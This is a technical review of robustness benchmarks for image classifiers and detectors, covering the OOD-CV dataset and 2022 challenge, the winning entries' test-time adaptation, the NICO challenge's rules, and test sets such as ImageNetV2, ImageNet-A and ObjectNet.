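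Results from Dünkel and colleagues give reasonable support to the organisers' claim that transformers have no special advantage, though individual networks differ. The team tested networks on generated pictures with 14 kinds of shift and divided each network's loss of accuracy by that of AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, so lower scores are better. A standard transformer, ViT-B/16, scored 0.926, while DeiT3, which has the same basic design but a more modern training recipe, scored 0.610. Among convolutional networks, the modern ConvNeXt scored 0.686 and the older ResNet-152 scored 0.790. The two transformers' scores are much further apart than those of DeiT3 and ConvNeXt, and ConvNeXt moves ahead of DeiT3 when the scores are adjusted for accuracy on unshifted pictures.

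A more radical change is to build 3D models of objects into the network. NeMo, a pose-estimation network, has a box-shaped mesh for each class with learned features attached to it, and it searches for the pose in which the mesh best reproduces the photograph's features. In the organisers' pose-estimation tests, it beat a ResNet-50 by 11.7 points on unusual poses and 8.2 on unusual shapes, but by about a point or less on texture, context and weather. NeMo is a poor classifier. When Jesslen and colleagues had it choose the class whose mesh fitted best, it averaged 46.3% on the OOD-CV shifts. Their own network, NOVUM, averaged 85.2%. It represents each class by about 1,100 points on a box and trains the features at these points to differ between classes. When classifying, it ignores where the points are and checks only how well their features match the picture, but the 3D structure still matters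 during training. Replacing it with a single feature per class cut accuracy on heavily occluded photographs from 59.2% to 44.0%. NOVUM needs a 3D pose for every training image, which few datasets have. Several of OOD-CV's creators also worked on NeMo and NOVUM, so an independent comparison would be useful.

### Two shifts at once

The organisers also built extra test sets in which a geometric shift (shape or pose) occurs together with another one. If two shifts acted independently, each would remove the same fraction of correct answers whether or not the other was present. For pose and context in version 1, the expected accuracy would be

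85.2% × (73.8 / 85.2) × (78.7 / 85.2) ≈ 68.2%.

The measured accuracy was 60.7%. In version 2 the same calculation gives 59.0%, and the network achieved 43.5%. Other combinations follow the same pattern.

| Combination | Version 1 expected | Version 1 measured | Version 2 expected | Version 2 measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape + texture | 65.5% | 62.8% | 55.4% | 45.7% |
| Shape + context | 67.6% | 63.6% | 53.3% | 44.0% |
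| Shape + weather | 59.5% | 51.2% | 58.5% | 48.3% |
| Shape + occlusion | – | – | 47.9% | 36.7% |
| Pose + texture | 66.0% | 61.9% | 61.3% | 47.1% |
| Pose + context | 68.2% | 60.7% | 59.0% | 43.5% |
| Pose + weather | 59.9% | 49.8% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
| Pose + occlusion | – | – | 53.1% | 40.1% |

All 14 measured values are below the expected ones, by 3 to 10 points in version 1 and 9 to 16 in version 2. Unlike the ranking of single shifts, this result held when the photographs changed.

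A plausible reason is that a change can shrink the correct answer's lead without lowering accuracy. Suppose the logit for "bus" is five points above the next highest. An odd angle might cut this lead to two, and a strange background might do the same on its own. The network would still answer "bus" in either case, but the two changes together would erase the lead and cause an error.

The combined test sets could also be harder because they have a different mix of classes, or because a photograph with two oddities shows each in a more extreme form. Pasted occluders allow a cleaner comparison. Kaushik and colleagues pasted them over the OOD-CV test photographs, and covering 20–40% of the object lowered the accuracy of their 15 methods by between 18 and 30 points. On ordinary photographs, the same amount of cover lowered the accuracy of the ResNet-50 in the *NOVUM* experiments by only 5.5 points.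 The networks and training differ, so the drops are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large and in the direction expected from the organisers' results.

### Detection and the effect of cropping

An object detector takes a whole photograph, draws a box around each object and names it. Its usual score, mean average precision (mAP), is high when it finds most of the objects and raises few false alarms. Version 1 uses mAP@50, in which a box counts if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two cover. Version 2 reports plain mAP, which normally also averages over stricter overlap requirements, so its scores are lower. The organisers tested Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector.

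| Score | IID | Shape | Pose | Texture | Context | Weather | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, mAP@50 | 72.6 | 61.6 | 62.4 | 56.3 | 35.6 | 50.7 | – |
| Version 2, mAP | 40.6 | 34.9 | 30.4 | 34.6 | 27.0 | 28.3 | 10.0 |

Context hurts performance the most of the five original factors in both versions, although in version 2 it is only slightly worse than weather. The text of *OOD-CV-v2* still gives the version 1 figure for context, a fall of 37 points, but the new table shows 13.6. Zhao and colleagues conclude that detectors rely strongly on surroundings and that different tasks depend on different visual cues.

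Cropping offers a simpler explanation. The classifier receives only what is inside the box, so it gets less unusual context than the detector, and their scores can differ even if both rely on context equally. The detector can also miss the object altogether, which the classifier can't do because a person has already located the object.

The version 2 results suggest that cropping only partly explains why unusual context hurt the classifier less than the detector. In version 1, the detector lost 51% of its IID score in unusual contexts and the classifier lost 8%. In version 2, the losses were 33% and 22%. The organisers cropped the classifier's pictures both times, so if cropping caused most of the gap, the gap should have stayed about the same. The new scoring method is unlikely to have narrowed it, because the detector's percentage losses for shape and weather hardly changed. The newer context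 photographs must be difficult partly because of something inside the box, which a crop can't remove. Running one classifier on both the cropped and the whole photographs would show how much the surroundings contribute.

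## How the competition was scored and how it was won

The 2022 competition had separate tracks for classification, object detection and 3D pose estimation. The OOD-CV Workshop (2022) offered a total of $10,000 to the winners and runners-up. The regranting program of the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, sponsored the workshop.

All teams received the same labelled photographs for training. Phase 1 opened on 30 June with a first set of test images for teams to try out their methods. On 25 September the organisers released a second set without labels and gave teams until 30 September to submit predictions. An entry's final score was its average accuracy on the unusual images in this second set. CodaLab's submission page, *OOD-CV Challenge 2022 (Pose Estimation Track)* (2022), lists a reward of 3,300 dollars, about a third of the prize pool, and a later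 closing date of 2 October.

### What counted as outside data

Teams could train only on data the organisers provided, and prizewinners had to submit their code so that the organisers could check compliance. After a participant asked about ImageNet on the competition's forum (wooks527, 2022, *Questions related with ImageNet-1K Dataset*), the organisers made a large exception, allowing teams to use the ImageNet-1K training images and class labels but not the boxes drawn around the objects.

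This exception may have brought back some photographs that annotators had removed from the training set. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), who won the detection track, trained directly on ImageNet-1K's pictures of the ten classes, which raised their phase 1 score from 83.24 to 85.34. They mention no check for the removed photographs in their report, *1st Place Solution for ECCV 2022 OOD-CV Challenge Object Detection Track*.

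### A cap on ordinary accuracy

An entry was also invalid if it did too well on ordinary pictures. In the classification track, accuracy on the IID test images had to stay below 91.1%. The organisers arrived at this cap by training their baseline network five times:

cap = mean accuracy + 3 × standard deviation.

If the baseline was the ResNet-50 that averaged 85.2% in the first OOD-CV paper, the standard deviation was (91.1 − 85.2) / 3, or about two percentage points. The caps were 79.9 mAP@50 for the detection track and 68.7% of poses within 30 degrees of the truth for the pose track.

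The only reason given in the rules for the cap is that the challenge aims to measure robustness to the nuisance factors. Presumably, the concern is that a generally better network labels both ordinary and unusual images more accurately, so a team could otherwise win by using the most powerful network available, even if its accuracy dropped as much on unusual images as a weaker network's. The cap forces teams to gain most of their advantage on the unusual images.

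The cap was fairly loose, since a network could beat the average ResNet-50 by almost six points without exceeding it. Oddly, the formula gives entrants more room when the baseline's accuracy varies more from run to run.

### The winning classifier

A team from the research institute of Hikvision, a Chinese maker of surveillance cameras, won the classification track. *1st Place Solution for ECCV 2022 OOD-CV Challenge Image Classification Track* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes the entry. The team started from Swin V2-B, a vision transformer with 86.9 million weights, pre-trained on ImageNet-1K. They trained it on the challenge's photographs, which they altered in several ways to imitate the nuisance factors.

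The team's main alteration was to cut objects out of one picture and paste them into another. This requires each object's outline, but the team had only class labels for ImageNet, so they used MCTformer, a network that learns to outline objects from class labels alone. They distorted, rotated, flipped and recoloured the cut-out vehicles and furniture to vary shape, pose and texture, then pasted them onto pictures of unrelated things to vary the context. They also pasted unrelated objects over pictures of the ten classes to imitate occlusion.

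The team also added artificial rain, snow, fog and sunshine to training pictures, and used two standard methods, AutoAugment and CutMix. AutoAugment applies combinations of simple edits selected by a search program. CutMix replaces a rectangle of one picture with a piece of another and splits the label between them according to the area each fills.

### Training on the test images

So far the method used only training data. The next stage is test-time adaptation, in which a trained network learns from the unlabelled test images before giving its final answers. Guo and colleagues treated this as a problem of learning from labels that are partly wrong, and they modified an existing method for such problems called DivideMix. It works roughly as follows:

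1. The trained network labels every test image. On the phase 1 images, about 9% of these labels would have been wrong.
2. Two further networks train on the images with these labels. For each image, they calculate a loss, −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the assigned label. The loss is 0.05 if p is 0.95 and 2.3 if p is 0.10. Networks tend to learn patterns that many images share before they memorise exceptions, so a high loss suggests a wrong label.
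3. From the losses, DivideMix estimates the probability w that each label is right. Images with a w above a threshold keep their labels and the rest lose them. Guo and colleagues raised the threshold from the usual 0.5 to 0.8, so that fewer wrong labels survived.
4. A kept label becomes w × (old label) + (1 − w) × (network's prediction). If w is 0.9 for the label "bus" and the network gives "bus" 0.6 and "train" 0.4, the new label is 0.96 bus and 0.04 train. An image without a label gets a guess based on the predictions of both networks.
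5. The networks train on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels. Guessed labels carry a squared-error penalty, which punishes confident disagreement less severely than the usual loss does.

The networks predict labels from lightly altered copies of an image and train on heavily altered ones, which pushes them to predict the same label for both. With DivideMix, the networks can still eventually memorise the bad labels after many epochs, so Guo and colleagues had them relabel the test images every three epochs.

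Two final steps combined several predictions for each image. The team ran the network on ten crops of the image (the four corners and the centre, each with its mirror image). They also trained four adapted networks with different settings and chose one as an anchor. If the anchor's prediction was confident, they accepted it, and otherwise they used the predictions of all four networks. They measured confidence by entropy, −Σ p log p, which is near zero when the probabilities are concentrated on one class. A prediction counted as confident if its entropy was below two thirds of the average for the test set, so even this last step depended on the other test images.

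With ten crops and four networks, a prediction took up to 40 times as much computation as one pass through a single network. Training each network took 12 hours on eight graphics processors.

### Where the accuracy came from

Guo and colleagues measured the effect of each stage on the phase 1 images. The last column gives the final entry's results on the phase 2 images, a different and evidently harder set.

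| Test images | Swin V2-B | + AutoAugment, CutMix | + pasting, simulated weather | + training on test images | + ten crops | Final entry, phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IID | 90.90 | 90.94 | 90.80 | 87.10 | 87.10 | 90.68 |
| Shape | 85.97 | 86.99 | 87.09 | 88.99 | 89.40 | 85.11 |
| Pose | 90.56 | 90.46 | 90.56 | 93.77 | 94.23 | 85.48 |
| Context | 87.67 | 88.73 | 89.26 | 96.30 | 97.18 | 88.28 |
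| Texture | 95.25 | 95.77 | 95.25 | 96.81 | 97.35 | 77.50 |
| Occlusion | 83.63 | 86.32 | 91.74 | 93.84 | 94.96 | 97.99 |
| Weather | 92.09 | 92.38 | 93.34 | 95.18 | 95.55 | 87.80 |
| Mean of the six shifts | 89.19 | 90.11 | 91.21 | 94.15 | 94.78 | 87.03 |

The cap clearly did not stop teams from gaining a large advantage by choosing a strong network. Before any special treatment, Swin V2-B was within 0.2 points of the cap on IID images and lost less than two points on the unusual ones. In the organisers' version 1 experiments, ResNet-50 lost between 6.5 and 16 points, depending on the nuisance factor, though the test images may not have been the same.

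Training on the test images added more than any other later stage, 2.94 points on average and 7 on context. It also lowered IID accuracy by 3.7 points. Guo and colleagues attribute this loss to the test set containing more unusual images than ordinary ones. The loss isn't inevitable, since three of the four adapted networks in phase 2 scored between 89.2% and 90.9% on IID images, while the fourth fell to 85.4%.

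Any such loss weakens the cap, because the organisers applied it to the final predictions. A team could start with a network well above 91.1% IID accuracy and still comply if adaptation lowered that accuracy enough. The Hikvision network was under the cap from the start.

Guo and colleagues give no phase 2 result without adaptation, so readers can't tell from their report how much adaptation contributed to the winning 87.03%. For the detection winners, adapting a network to the phase 2 images raised the score from 68.26 to 71.34, whereas adaptation in phase 1 raised it by only 0.6. The biggest improvement in the detection track, however, came from altering the training images more heavily, which raised the phase 1 score from 74.43 to 83.24.

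### Pasting objects to pass a test made by pasting

The pasting and weather stage raised average accuracy by 1.10 points, and 82% of this gain came from occlusion, where accuracy rose by 5.42 points. Accuracy rose by 0.53 points for context, which the team had also tried to imitate by pasting, and fell by 0.52 points for texture.

A likely reason is that the occlusion training pictures resembled the test images. Their occluders were pasted in, as they are in *OOD-CV-v2*. The organisers probably made the competition's occluded images the same way, though the rules don't say so. If they did, the winning team had trained its network on nearly the same kind of edited picture. A network could learn from such pictures to ignore objects with unnaturally sharp edges, which would help much less when a real lamp post stands in front of a real car. This is an inference that neither Guo and colleagues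 nor the organisers tested.

The phase 2 results fit this explanation. The final entry labelled 97.99% of the occluded images correctly, a higher accuracy than on ordinary images, although occlusion was the hardest factor for the organisers' ResNet-50 in the second version of the dataset. Occlusion itself is unlikely to have made the objects easier to recognise. The mix of classes may also have helped, since cars, which have a familiar outline, make up almost a third of the occluded images in that version.

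The texture score, by contrast, fell from 97.35% in phase 1 to 77.50% in phase 2. If furniture was as common in phase 2's texture photographs as in those of the dataset's second version, the drop may reflect difficulty with patterned chairs and sofas more than a general weakness with unusual textures.

### Does adaptation count as robustness?

The published rules did not mention training on test images. On 26 September, a day after phase 2 opened, Zhongqiang.Zhang (2022) asked on the forum whether teams could use the unlabelled phase 2 data. The answer was that teams could train on the phase 2 images but not on the phase 1 images, even without labels. They could use the phase 1 images to choose between models. The winning method was therefore within the rules, though a team that relied on the website might not have known it was allowed.

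During phase 2, the organisers corrected the test labels on the server and rescored earlier submissions, as they explained to mmmmimic (2022) in *The server seems to be acting abnormally*. A few days later, another participant, wujiekd (2022), suspected a leak of test data because the scores were so different from those of phase 1 (*Questioning the second stage*). The organisers replied that they would contact all participants to make sure they had played fair. Harder images and permitted adaptation could have changed the teams' scores and ranking without any cheating.

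A good practical argument for counting adaptation as robustness is that a system in use constantly receives unlabelled images, and ignoring them would be wasteful. Zhao, Chen and colleagues point out that a company can train a network on its own servers and let the customer adapt it to local images. Neither side has to send its images to the other, which protects privacy and avoids moving large amounts of data. A hospital that installs a new scanner might collect a few thousand images and adapt its software before relying on the results.

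The argument is much weaker for edge cases. Adaptation requires many unusual images in advance, but a car has to recognize the first overturned bus it encounters from a single image. The test set is also much easier to adapt to than a real stream of images, because every image shows one of the ten classes and most are unusual, a mixture that would never occur outside the competition. An image is out of distribution only relative to a training set, so it is doubtful that the term still applies to images the network has just trained on.

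The phase 1 figure before adaptation, 91.21%, is therefore the better guide to how this classifier would handle a single unusual photograph. A compromise would be to adapt a network to half of the unusual images and score it on the other half. This would at least show whether what it learned about snow or odd angles carries over to new images.

### The NICO challenge

By contrast, another competition at the same conference banned pre-trained weights altogether. *NICO Challenge* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2022) describes its two tracks, which were based on NICO++, a dataset that sorts photographs by context, such as grass, water or dim light. The organisers imposed the ban to keep knowledge of the test contexts out of the models and to encourage new methods instead of additional data.

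The organisers strictly enforced the ban on external data. Their forum account, NICO-official (2022), warned in *NO external data (including ImageNet) can be used in both the pretraining* that a popular software library loads ImageNet weights by default. They let teams use ImageNet's average pixel values to standardise the brightness of pictures, since these contain no information about contexts. At the end, they retrained the top ten teams' models from random weights and tested them on private images.

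The NICO organisers also refused requests to learn from test images. They told lilei (2022), in *Can I include the unlabeled test dataset in the training set?*, that the test data had to remain unseen. A few days earlier, the same participant had asked about batch normalisation, which rescales features by their average and spread, in *Can I open the BatchNormalization when the model is evaluated on the OOD dataset?* (2022). The organisers did not allow even these statistics to be recalculated on the test images. They explained to vtddggg (2022), in *If we can use model ensemble or test-time augmentation?*, that the challenge was about generalisation, not adaptation.

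| | OOD-CV | NICO |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet pre-training | allowed | banned |
| Training on unlabelled test images | allowed in phase 2 | banned |
| Combining several networks | used by the winners | allowed if eight processors could train them |
| Check on the final models | prizewinners' code | retraining of the top ten |

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2022) won NICO's domain generalisation task with the method described in *Bag of Tricks for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, which scored 88.16% on the public test set and 75.65% on the private one. The 12.5-point drop under such strict rules suggests that a public test set can overstate an entry's performance even when nobody trains on it, although the private contexts may have been harder.

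One reason is that teams can use a test set to choose between models. *NICO++* (2022) warns that releasing a validation set from the test contexts lets a team pick its luckiest training run or epoch. The OOD-CV organisers allowed teams to choose models using the unusual phase 1 images. The possible benefit is moderate. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues picked settings by their NICO++ test accuracy, which raised the average by 1.26 points in one group of contexts and 0.49 in another.

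### How much of the result comes from ImageNet?

Yu and colleagues also tested whether ImageNet pre-training leaks information about test images. They took a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet and trained it on several image collections, each time holding out one type of picture for testing. They compared training the whole network with training only the last layer, which leaves the ImageNet features unchanged. A network that learns to generalise from the new training pictures should do better when all its weights can change.

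The table shows their results for two collections, ordered by the distance between each type of picture and ImageNet. (The distance is the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the feature statistics of two sets of images.)

| Test pictures | Distance from ImageNet | Last layer only | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeHome, real photographs | 57 | 79.7% | 75.7% |
| OfficeHome, art | 62 | 64.0% | 61.1% |
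| OfficeHome, product pictures | 78 | 77.7% | 73.9% |
| OfficeHome, clip art | 92 | 50.3% | 51.1% |
| PACS, photographs | 104 | 97.7% | 97.4% |
| PACS, paintings | 128 | 71.8% | 86.1% |
| PACS, cartoons | 149 | 53.8% | 80.4% |
| PACS, sketches | 210 | 45.9% | 77.1% |

Training the whole network did not help or did harm on pictures close to ImageNet, but it added 31 points on sketches. Yu and colleagues conclude that pre-training leaks test information and that a method can score well by preserving ImageNet features instead of learning from the training pictures.

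"Leak" is a strong word for this, because ImageNet features may just be good for photographs, and further training on a small collection may damage them. When Yu and colleagues switched to pre-training without labels, training the whole network became clearly better again. They take this as evidence that the ImageNet labels caused the leak, but the label-free features were also weaker, which leaves more to learn from the new pictures whether or not anything has leaked. On OfficeHome, the best label-free ResNet-50 reached 57.3% with all its weights trained, compared with 65.5% for the network pre-trained with labels.

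The paper ranks ten training methods with and without pre-training. The ranking with labelled pre-training had a correlation of only 0.26 with the ranking of methods trained from scratch, while label-free pre-training gave 0.58 and 0.60. These differences could easily be chance, because there were only ten methods and many scored within a point of each other. SWAD, which averages a network's weights over the course of training, came first every time. Five of the six authors also worked on the NICO challenge, so the paper is partly a defence of the challenge's rules.

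Whichever interpretation is right, the result applies strongly to OOD-CV, which tests networks on photographs of classes that ImageNet also contains. Guo and colleagues report no run without ImageNet, so we can't tell how much of their score came from training on the challenge's photographs and how much from pre-training. Banning pre-training would fix this but make the test less realistic, because hardly anyone trains a classifier from scratch when a pre-trained one is available. Yu and colleagues accept this point and recommend pre-training without labels as a compromise.

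### Later editions

The workshop returned in October 2023 at ICCV, another large computer-vision conference. Of the 17 papers in CVF's *The 2nd Workshop and Challenges for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Computer Vision* (2023), five have titles about adapting a network to new kinds of images, so adaptation had become a substantial part of the field's work. An undated page of the OOD-CV Workshop, probably for this edition, lists three competitions. One reused the OOD-CV images. The other two concerned new classes. In open-set recognition, a program must detect that an image belongs to no known class, and in category discovery, it must also sort such images into groups.

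The title of the third workshop, held on 30 September 2024, ends in "Computer Vision Foundation Models" (ECCV, 2024). Foundation models are large networks pre-trained on broad collections of data. The competitions had moved further from the original one. CodaLab's *OOD-CV Workshop SSB Challenge 2024 (Generalized Category Discovery Track)* (2024) and an open-set track continued the work on new classes. *Solution for OOD-CV Workshop SSB Challenge 2024 (Open-Set Recognition Track)* (Feng, Chao and colleagues, 2024) describes the method that came second in the open-set track. It ranked a new-class image as less familiar than a known one in about 80% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Another contest, CodaLab's *OOD-CV UNICORN Challenge 2024* (2024), shares its name with a benchmark for vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words.

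The 2024 workshop is the last known edition. ECCV's workshop programme for Malmö on 8 and 9 September 2026 includes sessions on uncertainty and on safe world models for robots, but none in the OOD-CV series (ECCV, 2026).

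## Other ways of building hard test images

The OOD-CV team found its unusual photographs by searching the web and sorting the results by hand. Researchers who test classifiers trained on ImageNet have used at least five other methods. Each makes images hard in a different way and also affects the scores in ways that are easy to mistake for a weakness of the classifier.

### Repeating the original collection

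In the mildest of these tests, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*) collected new images by repeating the process used for ImageNet's validation set as closely as they could, with no deliberate changes. Researchers had been choosing between networks by their accuracy on the original images for almost ten years, so the published scores might have come partly from adaptation to those particular images.

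To build ImageNetV2, a test set of 10,000 images, the team collected candidates from Flickr using ImageNet's documented search queries and a similar range of upload dates. Workers on Mechanical Turk saw grids of 48 pictures and selected those that showed a given class. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. The grids also included some of ImageNet's validation images, so the team could measure selection frequencies for both collections. For each class, the team then drew ten new pictures with about the same mix of selection frequencies as the originals.

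Every network was less accurate on the new test set, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, ResNet-152 from 78.3% to 67.0%, and the most accurate network from 82.9% to 72.2%. Random variation in which 10,000 pictures were drawn explains about one point at most. Overfitting to the old images is also an unlikely cause, because the newest networks should then have lost the most accuracy, but they lost slightly less than the older ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder.

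They also built two other test sets from the same candidates, which show how much the selection rule matters.

| Rule for choosing pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same mix as ImageNet (ImageNetV2) | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| Ten highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 |

ImageNet's own images averaged 0.71, so ImageNetV2 should have been no harder than the original. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found that the matching had gone wrong because ten workers give only a noisy estimate of how easy a picture is. They compare this to matching a pile of fair coins to a pile of coins that always land heads. If someone flips every coin ten times, about one fair coin in a thousand will come up heads each time. That coin will seem to match the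 rigged ones, but another ten flips would almost certainly show that it is fair.

ImageNet's pictures had already passed a quality filter and the Flickr candidates had not. A Flickr picture with a high reading is therefore more likely to have been lucky with its ten workers. In a simple model, the true selection frequencies follow one beta distribution for Flickr, with parameters α and β, and a slightly higher one for ImageNet, with parameters α + 1 and β. Matching on the votes of n workers then produces this mixture:

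n / (n + α + β) · p(ImageNet) + (α + β) / (n + α + β) · p(Flickr)

With α = β = 2 and ten workers, the new test set would be about 71% ImageNet-like pictures and 29% ordinary Flickr ones. More workers would reduce the Flickr share, but no finite number would remove it.

Engstrom and colleagues then showed each picture in both sets to 40 new workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, so the new pictures were harder to match to their labels. Adjusting for the new frequencies reduced the average drop in accuracy from 11.7 points to 5.7, and modelling the remaining noise reduced it to 3.6, give or take 1.5. About 8 of the 12 points therefore came from imperfect matching of selection frequencies between the two sets. The classifiers still failed on correctly labelled photographs, but mostly because the photographs were less clear examples of their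 class.

### Keeping the images a network gets wrong

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, wanted the opposite of a faithful copy. They used adversarial filtering, which means running a classifier on many images and keeping only those it gets wrong. Their test set, ImageNet-A, came about as follows:

1. They chose 200 ImageNet classes that are hard to excuse confusing, so that a typical error would be calling a Persian cat a candle, not mixing up two breeds of terrier.
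2. They downloaded photographs that users had already labelled or tagged, from the nature site iNaturalist, Flickr and the search engine DuckDuckGo.
3. They ran two ResNet-50 classifiers on ten crops of each photograph. They deleted it if any crop received the correct label, or if either network gave the correct class more than 15% confidence.
4. They kept at most 15 images of any one confusion, such as Persian cat for lynx, so that a few common errors would not dominate.
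5. Graduate students who had memorised the list of classes picked out clear pictures that showed only one of them.

For dragonflies, the team started with 81,413 photographs. The ResNet-50 filter left 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions left 1,452, and the students chose 80, or about one in a thousand of the original photographs. The full test set, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 images. A newly trained ResNet-50 labelled 2.17% of them correctly, whereas ordinary classifiers usually score at least 90% on normal pictures of the same classes. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that the students would score about 90% on the test set.

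The size of this drop is almost useless for estimating how often a classifier fails, because the team removed the images that ResNet-50 got right. *ImageNet-Hard* (Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) shows that the filter also distorts comparisons between networks.

| Network | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.2% | 1.8% | 14.2% | 21.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.8% | 0.2% | 36.2% | 35.4% |
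| ViT-B/32 | 75.8% | 9.6% | 30.9% | 41.3% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 75.0% | 71.3% | 66.3% | 87.7% |

ResNet-50 beats AlexNet by at least 14 points on every other test in the table but loses to it on ImageNet-A, most likely because the builders selected images that ResNet-50 misclassified. This selection probably also inflates the lead that ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, has over ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A. The two models have the same ImageNet accuracy, but ViT-B/32 scores nine points higher on ImageNet-A and five points lower on ObjectNet.

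However, the filter can't explain why networks with other designs also do so badly. If the errors were peculiar to ResNet-50, AlexNet would have scored far above 1.8%. Hendrycks and colleagues reasonably conclude that the networks share weaknesses. Among the remedies they tried, the best kind of data augmentation raised a ResNet-50's accuracy to 7.3%, pre-training on about ten times as many images raised it to 11.4%, and switching to the transformer DeiT-base gave 28.2%. Scores then rose quickly, with CLIP reaching 71.3% in the 2023 experiments. Taesiri and colleagues attribute CLIP's advantage to internet-scale training data, which made it more familiar with varied poses, styles and shapes.

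### Zooming in on the same images

Some errors on ImageNet-A depend on how the image is resized and cropped. The usual procedure resizes a photograph until its shorter side is 256 pixels, then cuts out the central 224 by 224 square, so a dragonfly that is small in the photograph is still small in the network's input.

Taesiri and colleagues resized each photograph to 36 scales and took nine crops at each scale, centred on the cells of a three-by-three grid, which gave 324 views per photograph. They counted the network as correct if it labelled at least one view correctly. With 324 attempts at 200 classes, guesses could cover every class, so the results for the 36 most useful views are a better guide.

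| Network | ImageNet-A, one standard view | ImageNet-A, best of 36 views |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | – | 18.0% |
| AlexNet | 1.8% | 31.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.2% | 55.7% |
| ViT-B/32 | 9.6% | 68.4% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 71.3% | 97.2% |

These figures are upper limits, because the experimenters needed the correct label to know which view to count. They also chose the 36 views by how many misclassifications each one corrected. A fairer test is to enlarge every image and crop to the centre, which requires no labels. This raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 0.09% to 14.58% (the slightly different starting figure is the experimenters' own).

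Almost any change would have raised accuracy slightly, because the filter had picked images that ResNet-50 fails on in their ordinary framing. The newly trained ResNet-50 in the original experiments scored 2.17% without any zooming, so about 12 points probably come from the zoom. The ten crops in the original filter probably missed these cases, because the standard ten-crop method moves the window without changing the magnification much.

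For many ImageNet-A images, ResNet-50 has features that can identify the object, but it doesn't use them successfully when the object is small or surrounded by other things. A car with such a network would still misread the scene, but this failure needs a different remedy from a failure to recognise an odd shape. ResNet-50 also got 44% of the images wrong in all 36 views, so framing is far from a complete explanation.

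The position of the object matters too. When Taesiri and colleagues allowed zooming at only one of the nine positions, ResNet-50 scored about 25 points higher at the centre than at the worst position on ImageNet-A, and about 23 points higher on ObjectNet. On the other test sets, the gap was one to five points. A new network could therefore improve on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet by in effect magnifying the middle of the picture, without getting better at recognising unusual forms or poses.

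### Photographs with the pose assigned in advance

People who post a photograph of a chair usually show it upright, from the front and in a typical room. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) avoided this bias by commissioning new photographs with randomly chosen poses, viewpoints and backgrounds. In an ordinary collection, a kitchen background suggests that an object is more likely to be a toaster than a pillow. Choosing the background at random removes most of that clue, much as random assignment removes confounding factors in a medical trial.

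Workers on Mechanical Turk took the photographs at home with their phones. Each worker chose an object they had available from a list of ten short descriptions. The app then showed a box with labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair, and an animation turned the box to the required position. The worker took the object to the assigned room, turned it to match the box and photographed it from the assigned angle. The app almost never showed an example of the object, to avoid steering workers towards typical ones.

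The 50 rotations, four rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom and washroom) and three viewpoints made 600 combinations. 5,982 workers took 95,824 photographs, and the team kept 50,000. Many of the rejected pictures were photographs of a screen, taken by workers who didn't have the object.

ObjectNet has 313 classes, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet. On those classes, networks trained on ImageNet scored 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet. Barbu and colleagues forbid training on ObjectNet's images. They also put a one-pixel red border around each image so that people can find copies in other collections. Testers must remove the border before running a network on the images.

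Workers could match a randomly assigned rotation only to within about 20 degrees, and some objects are much harder to balance at odd angles than others, so the actual poses are less evenly spread than the assigned ones. The objects also had to be indoor items that were safe and easy to move, which excludes nearly all of OOD-CV's vehicles. With about 160 photographs per class, most of the 600 combinations are missing for any one class. The collection can be used to measure the average effect of a viewpoint, but not whether a teapot seen from above in a bedroom is especially hard to classify.

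Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, objected that the comparison with ImageNet was unfair. ImageNet pictures often show a single object close up, while ObjectNet pictures often show several, and an answer counts as correct only if it names the intended one. Borji drew a box around the intended object in all 18,574 photographs of the 113 shared classes and ran six networks on the cropped pictures.

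Cropping raised accuracy by 20 to 30 points in these runs. For bananas it rose from 26.9% to 70.3%. However, the original code was not available, and Borji's networks did worse on whole photographs than the published results. Compared with the published results, cropping recovered only about 10 to 15 points. Even if it could add 30 points to the published scores, Borji estimates, a gap of at least 15 would remain. Some of that gap is due to wrong labels and to objects that people can hardly recognise either, such as a tennis racket in one of the examples. (In a pilot study by Barbu and colleagues, people named about 95% of the objects correctly.)

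Not all of the recovered points correct a mistake. A tight crop removes competing objects, which arguably should not count against the network, but it also removes most of the background, which ObjectNet varies on purpose. It also enlarges the object in the frame, and the zooming experiments suggest that this helps by itself. Nobody has separated the three effects here. Barbu and colleagues describe many of the backgrounds as not particularly cluttered, whereas Borji believes they are more cluttered than ImageNet's but did not count the objects. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) repeats the clutter explanation and suggests labelling every object in the photographs, which would help settle the question.

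### Computed damage and changes of style

Computed corruptions leave the original photograph available for comparison. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies artificial damage to ImageNet's validation images. *RobustART* (2021) lists 15 kinds of damage in four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital effects), each at five levels of severity, for a total of 75 damaged versions of every image, or 3.75 million pictures if all 50,000 validation images are used.

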